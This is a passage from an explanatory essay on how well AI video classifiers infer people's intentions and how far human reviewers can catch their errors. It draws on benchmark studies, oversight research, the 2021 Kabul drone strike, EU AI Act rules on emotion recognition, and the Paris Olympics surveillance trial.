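The video model on its own lost the most. It ranked "drive" above "push" in the stroller example, probably because both verbs fit a picture of a moving stroller. Li and colleagues conclude that such models rely on surface patterns, and that common-sense reasoning like GPT-4's is closer to how people answer.

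The last row suggests instead that models may reject the altered answer because of its wording. GPT-4's score barely fell although it had no video, so it can't have relied on a correct interpretation of what the woman did. It could reject "to drive stroller" because English speakers don't normally say it. In a version of the test where the altered answer swapped "his" and "her", GPT-4's score without the video even rose, from 54.6 to 57.1 per cent. The question often mentions a man or a woman, which shows which pronoun is wrong, and a near-copy of the right answer may also help identify it.

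Some of the altered answers are also arguably correct. In one example, a girl who has fallen puts her hands on the floor before standing up. The official answer is "support herself", and the full system lost the point by choosing "balance herself". An error like this is very weak evidence about whether a system understands intentions.

These changes test whether a system is sensitive to wording. A better test of whether it uses context would keep the question and answers the same and change the video. For example, a man could point at a cup on a dinner table in one video, and the same man could point at the same cup beside a sink in another. The system would choose between "he wants a drink" and "he wants it washed" each time. A model without access to the video would give the same answer both times, so it would be right only once.

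### Above the human score

Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues (2026) reported much higher scores on the same questions in *IntentVLM*. Their system uses the idea behind inverse planning without its formula. One model proposes several goals that might explain what a person is doing, and a second selects the most plausible. When choosing from the five official answers, the second model was right 85.15 per cent of the time, compared with 78.49 per cent for people.

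This is far above what any model has achieved on these questions without the video, and it is good evidence against the claim that learned systems can't distinguish intentions in everyday scenes. It is weaker evidence that the system is better than people, because the model had trained on questions from the same collection and could learn which kinds of answer the question writers preferred. It also scored lower, at 79.93 per cent, on a second set of questions held back from training. Rahimi and colleagues claim only that it matches people.

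The system did much worse without the official answers. When Rahimi and colleagues compared its own wording with the correct answer, the overlap was about 19 per cent on a common measure of shared words. That figure is not comparable with 85 per cent, because answers with similar meanings, such as "he is thirsty" and "to get a drink", may share no words. But on a measure of similar meaning, the two-part system scored 34.7 per cent on the test questions, below the 41.0 per cent of an ordinary vision-language model with no extra training. Rahimi and colleagues suggest that a list of answers narrows the possibilities and lets a model exploit shortcuts.

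A fairer way to score free answers is to have a language model judge whether each one means the same as the official answer. *Human Behavior Atlas* (2025), a collection of tests of social understanding, does this for IntentQA. Its instructions allow different wording and minor additions, but not a different person or object. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (Ong, Ryan and colleagues, October 2026) used this method. Qwen3.5-9B scored 55.25 per cent, and 58.48 per cent after further training. This is more impressive than VGT's 51 per cent, because a model that has to write its own answer can rarely succeed by guessing.

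To handle ambiguity, their training method has the model give several answers to the same question. A fixed copy of the model then searches for observable evidence that would favour one answer over another. If "Nice job" could be praise or sarcasm, a tone of voice that contradicts the words is a better test than a smile, which fits both. If the checks can't separate two answers even after further attempts, the model receives no reward for either.

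Rahimi and colleagues also assume that the person on camera is not deceiving anyone or attempting the impossible. This is reasonable for a household robot guessing whether somebody wants tea or coffee, but for surveillance it excludes many important cases, such as a thief posing as a shopper. Even IntentQA includes some deception, like the player whose pointing was a trick, but nobody has shown that the system does well on those questions in particular.

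### Replies without words

Someone who says nothing when a friend asks for help moving house is probably refusing. In *Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning*, Eo and Lim (2026) tested language models on short written exchanges in which the reply was silence, an emoji or a described movement. The models received the behaviour as text, so they could not misperceive it in the way Gemini misperceived the mimes.

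People chose the right interpretation out of five 91 per cent of the time. The best of fifteen models, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 76 per cent, and GPT-4o scored 46 per cent. With ordinary spoken replies, Qwen2.5-72B scored 94 per cent and GPT-4o scored 82 per cent. The models' average score was lowest for silence, at 45 per cent, and highest for movements, at 67 per cent.

Many of the models' mistakes were thin descriptions. In one exchange, a person who has to write ten pages a day points at a broken laptop. The right answer is that they are explaining why they can't do it. One wrong answer is that they are responding with an action, which is true but leaves out what the gesture meant. Most of the models' errors were either vague in this way or too literal, such as taking an upward glance to mean that something was on the ceiling.

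A few worked examples substantially improved the scores. This suggests that some models could interpret the behaviour but hadn't understood how much interpretation the question called for. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and only six students provided the human score, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Eo and Lim also told everyone to assume that both speakers were taking part in the conversation in good faith, whereas outside the test a person who doesn't reply may not have heard.

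### Children and the people who look after them

The most recent of these tests, reported in *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), uses real video and newer models. Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues collected 1,208 clips, each about 12 seconds long, of young children with parents, teachers and other children. In one clip, a child might point across the dinner table at a cup and her mother might reach for it. Annotators watched without sound so that their labels depended only on what they could see.

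The questions fall into three groups, which a single score would mix together. The first group covers the setting, the child's age and the main activity. The second covers behaviour, such as whether two people are looking at the same object or what someone does at a given moment. The third covers how one person's action leads to another's.

| Type of question | People | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5 mini |
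|---|---|---|---|
| Age, place and main activity | 82.1% | 88.5% | 82.6% |
| Attention and actions | 92.4% | 73.7% | 69.3% |
| Interaction, all questions | 86.5% | 65.8% | 68.4% |
| Interaction: what caused a reaction | 86.1% | 76.7% | 70.5% |
| Interaction: what followed from an action | 94.0% | 58.3% | 59.6% |

The models matched or beat people at identifying the setting, but were much worse at identifying what people did in it. These much newer systems, tested on ordinary footage, showed the same weakness as the systems tested on mimes. They did worse on brief actions and often missed reactions between two children. When asked to describe a clip freely, GPT-5 mini mentioned 43.8 per cent of the interactions the annotators had recorded, and no other model mentioned more than 22 per cent.

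The models did better on questions about causes than on questions about consequences, possibly because the reason a child is crying or reaching can often be guessed from what usually happens in such scenes, while what the mother did next can only be seen in the video. Among the questions about interaction, people did best on those about consequences, perhaps because they could see the answer by watching.

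GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the two commercial models in the test, are small, cheap versions of their makers' systems. The largest commercial models would probably do better, but most surveillance operators have many hours of video to process and may well choose a cheap model.

### When context should change the answer

The second standard of grasping an action requires a classifier to give the right label both before and after a single fact changes. If somebody mimes a basketball shot, moving the figure from a court to a living room should not change the label. If somebody points at a cup, moving the cup from the table to the sink should change the label from a request for water to a request to wash up. A classifier that ignores the background can pass only the mime test, while one that always follows the background can pass only the cup test. Telling GPT-4o mini to consider only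 the person improved its answers about people pasted into the wrong scene, but the same instruction would make it harder to tell the two requests about the cup apart.

So success on either kind of test alone is weak evidence that a system uses context correctly. Scoring videos in pairs would give better evidence. Suppose a test has 100 pairs, and the two videos in each pair differ in one relevant fact, such as whether the chair has just asked for votes in favour or against, so they have different correct labels. A classifier that doesn't detect this fact will give both videos the same label. It can label up to 100 of the 200 videos correctly without getting both videos right in any pair. The test would also need pairs in which an irrelevant fact changed, such as the colour of the walls.

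The failures also have different causes. Gemini mostly misdescribed the mimes' movements, which better video models could correct without understanding social life any better. Eo and Lim's models had an accurate description but often stopped at its literal meaning. That is closer to the failure critics of classifiers have in mind, but a few examples reduced it. Neither failure is good evidence for a permanent limit. Such evidence would have to come from cases where the recording lacks the fact needed to classify the behaviour, because no improvement in the classifier would help there.

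Such cases are rare in these tests because a test needs correct answers. Cho and colleagues had three of their team label each mime without knowing what the actor had intended, and kept it only if at least two chose the same label. Li and colleagues included a question only if three annotators all agreed that it met their criteria. The criteria they describe concerned whether the action was physical and visible, and whether it was the same action as in other videos. Annotators could agree on the action and still disagree about the intention, and people still missed more than a fifth of the questions, so some ambiguity probably survived. But the rule would have removed many clips in which people could not agree on what somebody was visibly doing.

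This selection makes the tests fairer, because a model should not be marked wrong for choosing one of two equally good readings. It also makes the scores a poor guide to how well models classify ambiguous behaviour. A test would either leave out a film of the man at Anscombe's pump or give it a single official answer, such as "to fill the cistern". A model that gave this answer would be marked correct whether the man was working for his wages or trying to kill the people in the house.

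## What a human reviewer can and cannot check

Unlike a test, an alert in a shop or a station doesn't come with an official answer, so a person usually decides whether it is right by looking at the clip. According to the fifth step of the argument, a reviewer who sees the same recording as the classifier has no more evidence than it does. The sixth step is the conclusion that human oversight can't catch the classifier's errors.

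### Accepting or rejecting an output

Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024), in *AI, Meet Human*, define human oversight as a rule for accepting or rejecting a machine's output. Reviewers often know little about how the machine works, and for them the rule is

$$\rho(x, f(x), z) \in \{\text{accept}, \text{reject}\}.$$

Here $x$ is the recording, $f(x)$ is the machine's label, and $z$ is whatever the reviewer knows that the machine doesn't, either general expertise or a fact about the case. Punzi and colleagues give the example of a moderator checking messages on an online forum. A message may refer to something that happened elsewhere, and a moderator who has heard about it can judge the message better than a system that has only the text.

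Whether review can work depends on $z$, the information a reviewer has beyond the classifier's input $x$. The classifier calculates the label $f(x)$ from $x$, so a reviewer without $z$ has no information that the classifier lacked, and a second program could do the reviewer's job.

General expertise helps a reviewer infer more from the same recording. For example, people recognised far more of the mimed actions than Gemini 1.5 Flash, so a person checking that model's labels could have corrected many of them without further information. The fifth step is therefore wrong about classifiers that infer less from a recording than people do.

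Expertise helps much less when the recording fits two readings. With only the recording $x$, nobody can do better than choose the more common action, which is right with probability $\max_y P(y \mid x)$. Knowing a fact $z$ about the case changes this limit to $\max_y P(y \mid x, z)$, which may be much higher. For example, someone watching a silent clip of committee members with their hands up can tell whether they are voting for or against the motion if they have the minutes of the meeting, but not from the clip alone.

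In the shop with 1,000 customers, the system flagged 150 people for looking over their shoulders, and 60 of them were thieves. Suppose that nothing in the 150 clips helps to tell the thieves from the honest shoppers. Suppose also that a reviewer asks for receipts at the exit and finds that 85 of the 90 honest shoppers have one, and that 3 of the 60 thieves have picked up somebody else's.

| How the reviewer decides | Alerts upheld | Thieves among them | Share who are thieves |
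|---|---|---|---|
| Upholds every alert | 150 | 60 | 40% |
| Picks the 50 most suspicious clips | 50 | About 20 | About 40% |
| Upholds the alert if there is no receipt | 62 | 57 | 92% |

The reviewer who studies the clips, however carefully, is choosing at random and does no better than 40 per cent on average. A reviewer who rejected every alert would correctly clear the 90 honest shoppers but catch no thieves. A receipt helps the reviewer tell thieves from honest shoppers because people who have paid usually have one and thieves seldom do.

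A reviewer can use a receipt to check whether someone paid, but not what they intended. The example assumed that nobody forgets to pay, but in a real shop some people do, and like thieves, they have no receipt. The reviewer can ask them what happened, but a thief may also claim to have forgotten.

The other 40 thieves didn't look over their shoulders, so the system didn't flag them and the reviewer never sees them. Even a perfect review of the alerts can catch at most 60 of the 100 thieves.

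### What an effective reviewer needs

Information is only one requirement. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight is meant to reduce risk, and argue that a person can do this effectively only if they meet four conditions:

1. Causal power: they can change what the system does or what follows from it.
2. Epistemic access: they know enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
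3. Self-control: they can decide what to do and carry it out, which exhaustion or boredom may prevent.
4. Fitting intentions: they want to do the job properly.

A shop guard who can't cancel an alert fails Sterz and colleagues' first condition for effective oversight, which is causal power. One who has only the clip may fail the second, access to the relevant information. A guard at the end of a twelve-hour shift may fail the third, self-control. The fourth, fitting intentions, is doubtful if the shop pays guards for each person they stop. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, so how fully a reviewer must meet each condition depends on the setting.

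They also argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. If so, a shop that gives its guard only the clip can't fairly blame the guard for stopping an innocent customer. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

Their framework grew out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. It divides the knowledge condition into three requirements: the relevant information must be available, the reviewer must notice it, and the reviewer must interpret it correctly. A guard might have access to a receipt but overlook yesterday's date on it. Or the guard might notice that a customer has no receipt but not know that members of the shop's scheme pay at the end.

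Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three layers of oversight. In the real-time layer, people correct or stop individual outputs. In the systemic layer, people such as developers look for patterns across many cases and may retrain the system or change how an organisation uses it. In the compliance layer, people enforce laws and contracts. The fifth step is only about the real-time layer, so the sixth doesn't follow from it, even where the fifth is true. For example, a shop manager who compares a month of alerts with a month of receipts can find errors that no reviewer of clips could see.

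### Following the machine and overruling it

Reviewers who have all the information they need may still not use it. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, describes a strict way to measure this bias by counting the cases where a wrong output from the system overturned a person's correct first judgement. People can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

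In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or an enemy. The cadets then usually received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

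The study measured the two biases in the easier rounds, where people could check the answer for themselves, using cases where the AI had contradicted a person's first answer. Members of the public followed wrong advice in 9 per cent of these trials.

The cadets changed their answers less often than the public did. They were also nearly twice as likely to change them when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent against 4.6 per cent), while this made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of better-calibrated trust, and suggest that military education may be the reason. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than chance, and so had good reason to take advice.

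In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment that is closer to the routine checking of alerts. They had 2,784 people in the United States check carbon dioxide emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The right figure was in the table, so nobody needed outside knowledge. They varied whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong, whether people had to correct the figures they rejected, and whether people could earn a bonus for accuracy.

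People who had to supply corrections accepted more wrong figures. A guard who has to fill in a form each time he dismisses an alert has a similar reason to let it stand. The bonus had no consistent effect. The best predictor of performance was a person's attitude to AI, which Beck and colleagues had measured a week earlier in a seemingly unrelated survey. Sceptics caught more errors than enthusiasts.

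Most people in such experiments have no stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't all tested experts on tasks from their own field, while five of the nine recruited people from an online marketplace where workers earn more by working fast. When experts did show the bias on realistic tasks, the evidence for it was much weaker. Experts can still be misled, though. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites 2020 research in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

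The same book describes a study in which Green and Chen (2019) asked people to make decisions about defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make the decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the gap between how people treated black and white defendants. Judges in Kentucky at first adjusted their decisions to a risk tool, then drifted back to their old habits. The first group relied on the score and the judges came to disregard it, so it is hard to predict which mistake reviewers in a new setting will make.

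It is also hard to say how often either happens at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that research on oversight consists largely of artificial checking tasks and conceptual arguments, and that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI systems in their jobs.

### Green's critique of oversight policies

Ben Green, one of the researchers behind the risk-score experiment, reviewed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022). He found that the policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, though the evidence suggests they mostly can't. As a result, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because a government can answer any criticism by pointing to the person who checks the output. Green has since added that reviewers have tight schedules and many cases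 to get through, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

He proposes that institutions take over much of the burden. Before a government agency relies on human oversight, it would have to produce evidence that people can do what it asks of them.

Sterz and colleagues accept much of this but think the evidence is more mixed. In some studies operators did find a machine's errors, and training that includes known errors can help people recognise later ones. They also describe a promising way of dividing the work, in which the system proposes a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 95 per cent. If the set has only one label, the system applies it; otherwise a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, people who chose from such a set were more accurate than people who could choose any label. For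 a raised arm, a reviewer might receive "greeting or stretching" instead of a single label. This would show the reviewer that the clip is ambiguous, but choosing correctly would still require some knowledge of the case.

Green's critique is most persuasive when an agency adds a reviewer who has only the machine's inputs and too little time. It is less persuasive when the reviewer can look up a fact that settles the case, as with the receipts. It also gives little support to the sixth step, which covers every arrangement that lets people correct or stop a system. Requiring evidence before an agency may use an algorithm is one such arrangement, and Green thinks it would work better than the usual ones.

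### What a heat map explains

Developers often try to help reviewers by explaining the system's output. For images, a common explanation is a heat map, which colours the pixels that most affected the score. One simple version gives pixel $i$ the value

$$h_i(x) = \left| \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} \right|,$$

which measures how much the score would change if that pixel became slightly lighter or darker. For a flagged shopper, the map might highlight her turned head and the hand in her bag.

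The map depends only on the system and the clip. If a thief and an honest shopper produce the same clip, they produce the same map, so the map can't help a reviewer tell them apart. In practice the clips and maps would differ a little, but if the differences between the clips are unrelated to theft, the differences between the maps will be too.

A heat map is also limited because it identifies what caused the score, whereas the reviewer wants to know whether the woman is stealing. That depends on whether the goods are hers, whether the shop has agreed to let her take them, and whether she means to pay, and no pixel represents any of these. A turned head is evidence of theft only to someone who has some idea why a thief would look around, and that person can probably think of other reasons, such as looking for a child who has wandered off.

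A heat map can reveal that the system relied on something irrelevant. If a map had highlighted the table and not the hands when a network labelled the piano mime "massage back", a reviewer would have had good reason to distrust the label. Punzi and colleagues are fairly optimistic for this reason, and say that explanations have improved people's ability to monitor machines. Gaube and colleagues, who cite more recent work, conclude that explanations have limited effect and don't guarantee understanding. Kahn and colleagues add that some kinds of explanation make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. If a map highlights the hand in the bag, for example, a guard may well become more confident without having any new evidence of theft.

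### The drone strike in Kabul

People cannot always supply the meaning a classifier misses, although the sections so far rely on the assumption that they can. On 29 August 2021, people watched a man in Kabul on video from American drones for eight hours and misread what he was doing. They then killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

CENTCOM's *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (2021), a press briefing transcript, gives the official account. An attack at Kabul airport by ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians. Intelligence reports suggested that the group would use a white Toyota Corolla in its next attack, and linked its planners to a particular compound. At 8:52 a.m. three days after the airport attack, a white Corolla stopped at that compound, and drones followed it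 for the rest of the day.

The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American nutrition charity. The table compares the official account with reporting by Schmitt and Mazzetti (2021) in *The New York Times* and by other journalists.

| What the video showed | How the military read it | What Ahmadi was doing |
|---|---|---|
| He stopped at a compound and someone handed over a bag | Contact with ISIS-K | Collecting a colleague's computer on the way to work |
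| Men loaded heavy containers into the car | Loading explosives | Taking water home to his family |
| The car backed into a courtyard three kilometres from the airport | A bomb within minutes of its target | Arriving home |

The car reached the courtyard at 4:51 in the afternoon, and the missile hit it two minutes later.

The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, reviewed the strike and interviewed 29 people. His report is classified, but he described its findings to journalists. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*, he blamed mistakes in carrying out the operation, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. For example, the attackers at the airport had used a computer bag, so the analysts noticed when a computer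 bag changed hands. McKenzie had insisted that the compound did belong to ISIS-K. Said thought the intelligence itself was probably sound, and that the mistake was connecting it to that house and that car.

A small calculation shows how confirmation bias can mislead careful observers. Suppose they begin with a 10 per cent suspicion that a driver is planning an attack, which is odds of one to nine. They then see five things that an aid worker is just as likely to do as an attacker, such as loading containers. Each should leave the odds unchanged. If the observers treat each as twice as likely from an attacker, the odds become

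$$\frac{1}{9} \times 2^5 = \frac{32}{9},$$

or about 78 per cent. Watching for longer makes this worse, because every harmless act adds to the case against him.

The observers had a great deal of context ($z$ in the rule for oversight), but much of it concerned somebody else, and they lacked context about Ahmadi. In the 36 hours before the strike, they had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence, some of them conflicting. They saw Ahmadi go into a building that, as McKenzie admitted afterwards, contained an office of the charity. If they had known this, the bags and containers would have looked very different.

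The team also missed a child who was visible in the compound in footage from two minutes before the launch. CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike that killed 10* quotes Said's statement that they "100% did not pick up on the child". Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reports that he had weeks to study the same data, while they had hours. So a second reviewer with more time can sometimes find more in the same recording.

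Said called the strike an honest mistake and warned against drawing wider conclusions from it, because the team was defending an airport under extreme pressure. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* calls these findings remarkably narrow and argues that the case raises doubts about the drone programme's basic methods. One strike can't establish how often such methods fail, but it does show that people with hours of video, plenty of intelligence and strong reason to be careful can agree on the wrong interpretation.

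The error came to light quickly, but only after it had killed people. According to Michigan Public's *Reports* (2021), investigations by *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* had cast doubt by 11 September on the claim that the car carried explosives. McKenzie admitted the mistake six days later.

### Designing a better review

Sterz and colleagues recommend that reviewers make up their own minds before they see the system's label, because a label seen first acts as an anchor and makes people notice the evidence that fits it. They point out that forcing people to think about a case before deciding seems to reduce this effect, although it also makes them like the system less.

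To hide the system's label from a guard who reviews alerts, the shop would have to mix in clips that the system hadn't flagged. Otherwise, the guard would know that every clip had been flagged. Hiding the label also doesn't give the guard any more information about what happened. If a clip is ambiguous, the guard will often make the same mistake as the system even without seeing the label, and their agreement may give the shop false confidence.

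Wider context helps most when it is about the person in the recording and would differ depending on which interpretation is correct. For the shopper, the receipt or the membership list would probably help more than further footage of the same aisle. In Kabul, the useful context would have been the name of the organisation in the building. Said's review recommended a "red team" to argue against the prevailing interpretation. A member of that team could have asked what an aid worker's day would look like from above, and how it would differ from what the drones were showing.

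Asking the person concerned can reveal in seconds what hours of video do not show, because that person usually knows the answer. A parent who follows a child through a ticket gate can say so. People lie, and reviewers may refuse to believe them, as the French authorities refused to believe Cohen about his sheep. But an answer can often be checked. If a woman says she paid at the other till, the guard can check there. Being questioned is also unpleasant, and 90 of the 150 people flagged in the shop had done nothing wrong.

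None of this will help unless reviewers are free to act on what they find. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training them on cases where the system is known to be wrong, and making sure that overruling it doesn't count against them when their employer measures how fast they work. Beck and colleagues' result suggests that rejecting an alert should also take no more work than accepting it.

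To find thieves the system missed, the shop has to check people the system didn't flag. Suppose it asks 85 of the other 850 shoppers for a receipt each day, chosen at random. About four of them will be thieves. One day's result isn't a reliable guide, since the number could easily be one or seven. After ten similar days the shop will have found about 40, and can estimate that its system misses roughly 40 thieves a day, give or take a dozen. The drawback is that about 81 honest people have to show a receipt each day just because they were picked at random. But the shop also learns something about how the missed thieves behave. If many of them keep one hand inside a coat and never look round, the developers can add clips of this to the training data.

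## Human review in law and in deployed systems

A shop that uses a classifier can usually decide whether its guards see receipts or only video clips. European law now dictates some choices of this kind. It also limits what organisations may use machines to infer about people, drawing a distinction much like the one between a movement and its meaning.

### A smile and what it means

The European Union's 2024 AI Act defines "emotion recognition systems" in Article 3(39) as systems for identifying or inferring people's "emotions or intentions" from their biometric data, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* explains. Biometric data are data about a person's body or behaviour, such as an image of the face.

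Recital 18, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, defines the limits of the category. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 18* includes happiness, anger and contempt but excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a system that detects when a pilot is tired doesn't count. It also excludes the "mere detection of readily apparent expressions, gestures or movements", unless the system uses them to infer emotions. Bird & Bird's *What is an emotion recognition system under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* gives examples including a frown, a smile and the movement of hands, arms or head.

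Article 5(1)(f) bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, as the American privacy group EPIC (2024) notes in its comments to the Dutch data protection authority. The ban has applied since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The table shows how these rules would probably apply to a camera that watches a shop assistant.

| What the system reports | How the Act treats it |
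|---|---|
| He smiled | Detection of an expression, so not emotion recognition |
| He is tired | A physical state, so not emotion recognition |
| He is amused by the customer | Emotion recognition, which the Act bans at work unless the reason is medical or safety |
| He means to take money from the till | Unclear: the definition mentions intentions, but the ban mentions only emotions |

The last row matters most for behaviour classifiers, because surveillance labels are usually about a person's purpose and seldom about their feelings. Recital 18 lists "emotions or intentions", but every item, from sadness to amusement, is an emotion. A lawyer could therefore argue either way about whether the list covers an intention to steal.

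Biometric Update's *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition* quotes the Act's objection to emotion recognition, which is that emotional expression varies "considerably across cultures and situations, and even within a single individual". Geertz would have accepted this reason. But it is just as true in a railway station, where the Act doesn't ban such systems, and at least as true of how people show what they intend.

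Detecting is also easier to separate from inferring in a machine than in an organisation. Suppose a system tells a manager only that a shop assistant frowned at fourteen customers today. The manager will probably conclude that the assistant dislikes them, turning a thin description into a thick one with no more evidence than the machine had. Whether the ban covers this may depend on why the employer installed the system, since the definition refers to a system's purpose.

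### What the AI Act expects of an overseer

The Act allows emotion recognition in other places but classes it as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate in the circumstances, the overseers must be able to:

1. understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
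2. stay aware of automation bias
3. interpret the output correctly
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
5. stop it

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until two people with suitable training and authority have each confirmed it, although European or national law can exempt the police and border authorities.

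These requirements cover the overseer's power over the system and knowledge of how it works, but not knowledge of the case. An organisation could therefore meet all of them while its reviewers had only the recording. A second reviewer with the same recording would probably make the same guess as the first. A court might still decide that such oversight was not "effective", the word Article 14 uses for its general aim.

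No court will have to decide this soon, because the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending law came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules will now apply to stand-alone systems, including those in biometrics, from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They will apply to high-risk systems built into other products from 2 August 2028, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

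### Passengers who fit a profile

An earlier ruling by the EU's highest court requires human review when automated checks flag airline passengers as suspicious. An EU directive makes member states process airline booking records systematically to fight terrorism and serious crime. Special units compare the records with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria". Verfassungsblog (2023) quotes the European Commission as describing these criteria as a way to find passengers who match "certain abstract profiles", including people the authorities don't yet know.

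Suppose a man books a one-way ticket the night before a flight and takes no luggage. He may be carrying drugs for somebody, or he may have just heard that his mother is dying. The booking record can be the same in both cases.

A Belgian human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged Belgium's version of the rules. In June 2022 the Court of Justice of the EU upheld the directive but limited the powers under it to what is strictly necessary (*Euroopa Kohtu hinnangul nõuab põhiõiguste austamine broneeringuinfo direktiivis ette nähtud volituste piiramist*, 2022, the Estonian text of the court's press release). For example, a member state may not extend the scheme to flights within the EU unless it faces a real terrorist threat.

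The court also barred member states from using machine learning systems "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process", including the criteria and their weights. It reasoned that criteria a system can rewrite are no longer pre-determined, and that such a system could make the human review of matches pointless. It added that because these programs are opaque, nobody may be able to find out why one picked a particular passenger, who then can't effectively challenge the result in court, for instance as discriminatory.

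An officer must review each match individually, by non-automated means, before the unit passes it on. Member states must give officers clear and objective criteria for checking whether the passenger may really be involved in a serious crime and whether the match is discriminatory. If the officer's result differs from the automated one, the authorities must prefer the officer's.

The court's wording applies to systems that keep changing while in use, but opacity is also a concern with systems that don't. Many classifiers stay fixed after training. People review such a classifier before they use it, and its criteria are in a sense determined in advance. Yet an officer may find a score of $f_\theta(x) = 0.8$ just as hard to explain as one from a changing system, and the passenger may find it just as hard to dispute.

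The ruling also assumes that an officer can find the mistakes. This is reasonable if the officer can consult other records or enquire about the man with the one-way ticket. An officer who had only the booking would be in the same position as the shop guard who had only the clip.

### Eight situations at the Paris Olympics

France tested fixed classifiers of this kind on its security cameras around the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games. A law of May 2023 allowed the trial until 31 March 2025, and only to protect large sporting, recreational and cultural events. It prohibited facial recognition and other biometric techniques. It also set out a "principle of human primacy", under which the software could only draw attention to an event and could not by itself be the basis for any decision about a person.

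The Comité d'évaluation reported the trial's results in *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025). Its members were parliamentarians, academics, lawyers and representatives of the services that used the software. The Paris police, the railway company SNCF and the Paris transport operator RATP used software from Wintics, and the city of Cannes used a rival product from Videtics. Neither product learned from new footage once operators started using it, so any improvement during the trial came from better camera positions, better settings and more experienced staff.

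A decree listed eight situations that the software could look for. The table gives the committee's verdict on each, with some of the supporting figures.

| Situation | Verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Person or vehicle in a forbidden area | Mostly good | SNCF: 660 correct alerts, 233 false |
| Moving in the wrong direction | Mostly good | Police, Paralympics: 21 alerts, none false |
| Too many people in one place | Mostly good | RATP, Olympics: 305 correct, 41 false |
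| Sudden crowd movement | Uncertain | Police, Paralympics: 2 alerts, none false |
| Abandoned object | Uneven | SNCF: 206 correct, 423 false |
| Weapon | Uneven, and tested only in Cannes | Many false alerts at first, fewer later |
| Fire | Very poor | The software reacted to headlights and illuminated signs |
| Person on the ground after a fall | Very poor | In Cannes it took the pavement for a person |

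The software did best with situations that depend only on where people are, which way they are going and how many of them there are. These can be labelled without judging anyone's purpose. A suitcase standing alone, by contrast, is abandoned only if its owner has left it. If the owner is sitting just outside the picture, the software will still raise an alert, because nothing in the film shows that the owner is nearby. The committee says the difficulty with falls was distinguishing people who had fallen from people who were lying down on purpose.

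Many of these errors were too basic to show that classifiers fail where meaning comes in. The software confused fires with fountains at sunrise and sunset, though recognising a fire doesn't depend on anyone's intention. The Paris police gave up on detecting falls before the Games because the software mistook any object of about the right size for a person. In Cannes, stretching out an arm or scratching one's nose could set off a weapon alert. Better image recognition would remove many of these mistakes without any understanding of why people lie down.

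The software also made the reverse error, sometimes classing people who were sitting still, especially homeless people, as abandoned objects. A member of staff can correct this at a glance, which is a good argument for human review.

### Correct alerts that nobody needed

Even correct alerts were often useless because they reported things nobody needed to know about, such as a maintenance worker who was allowed to be on the tracks. The committee calls these operational false alarms and distinguishes them from technical ones, in which the software is wrong about what is in front of the camera.

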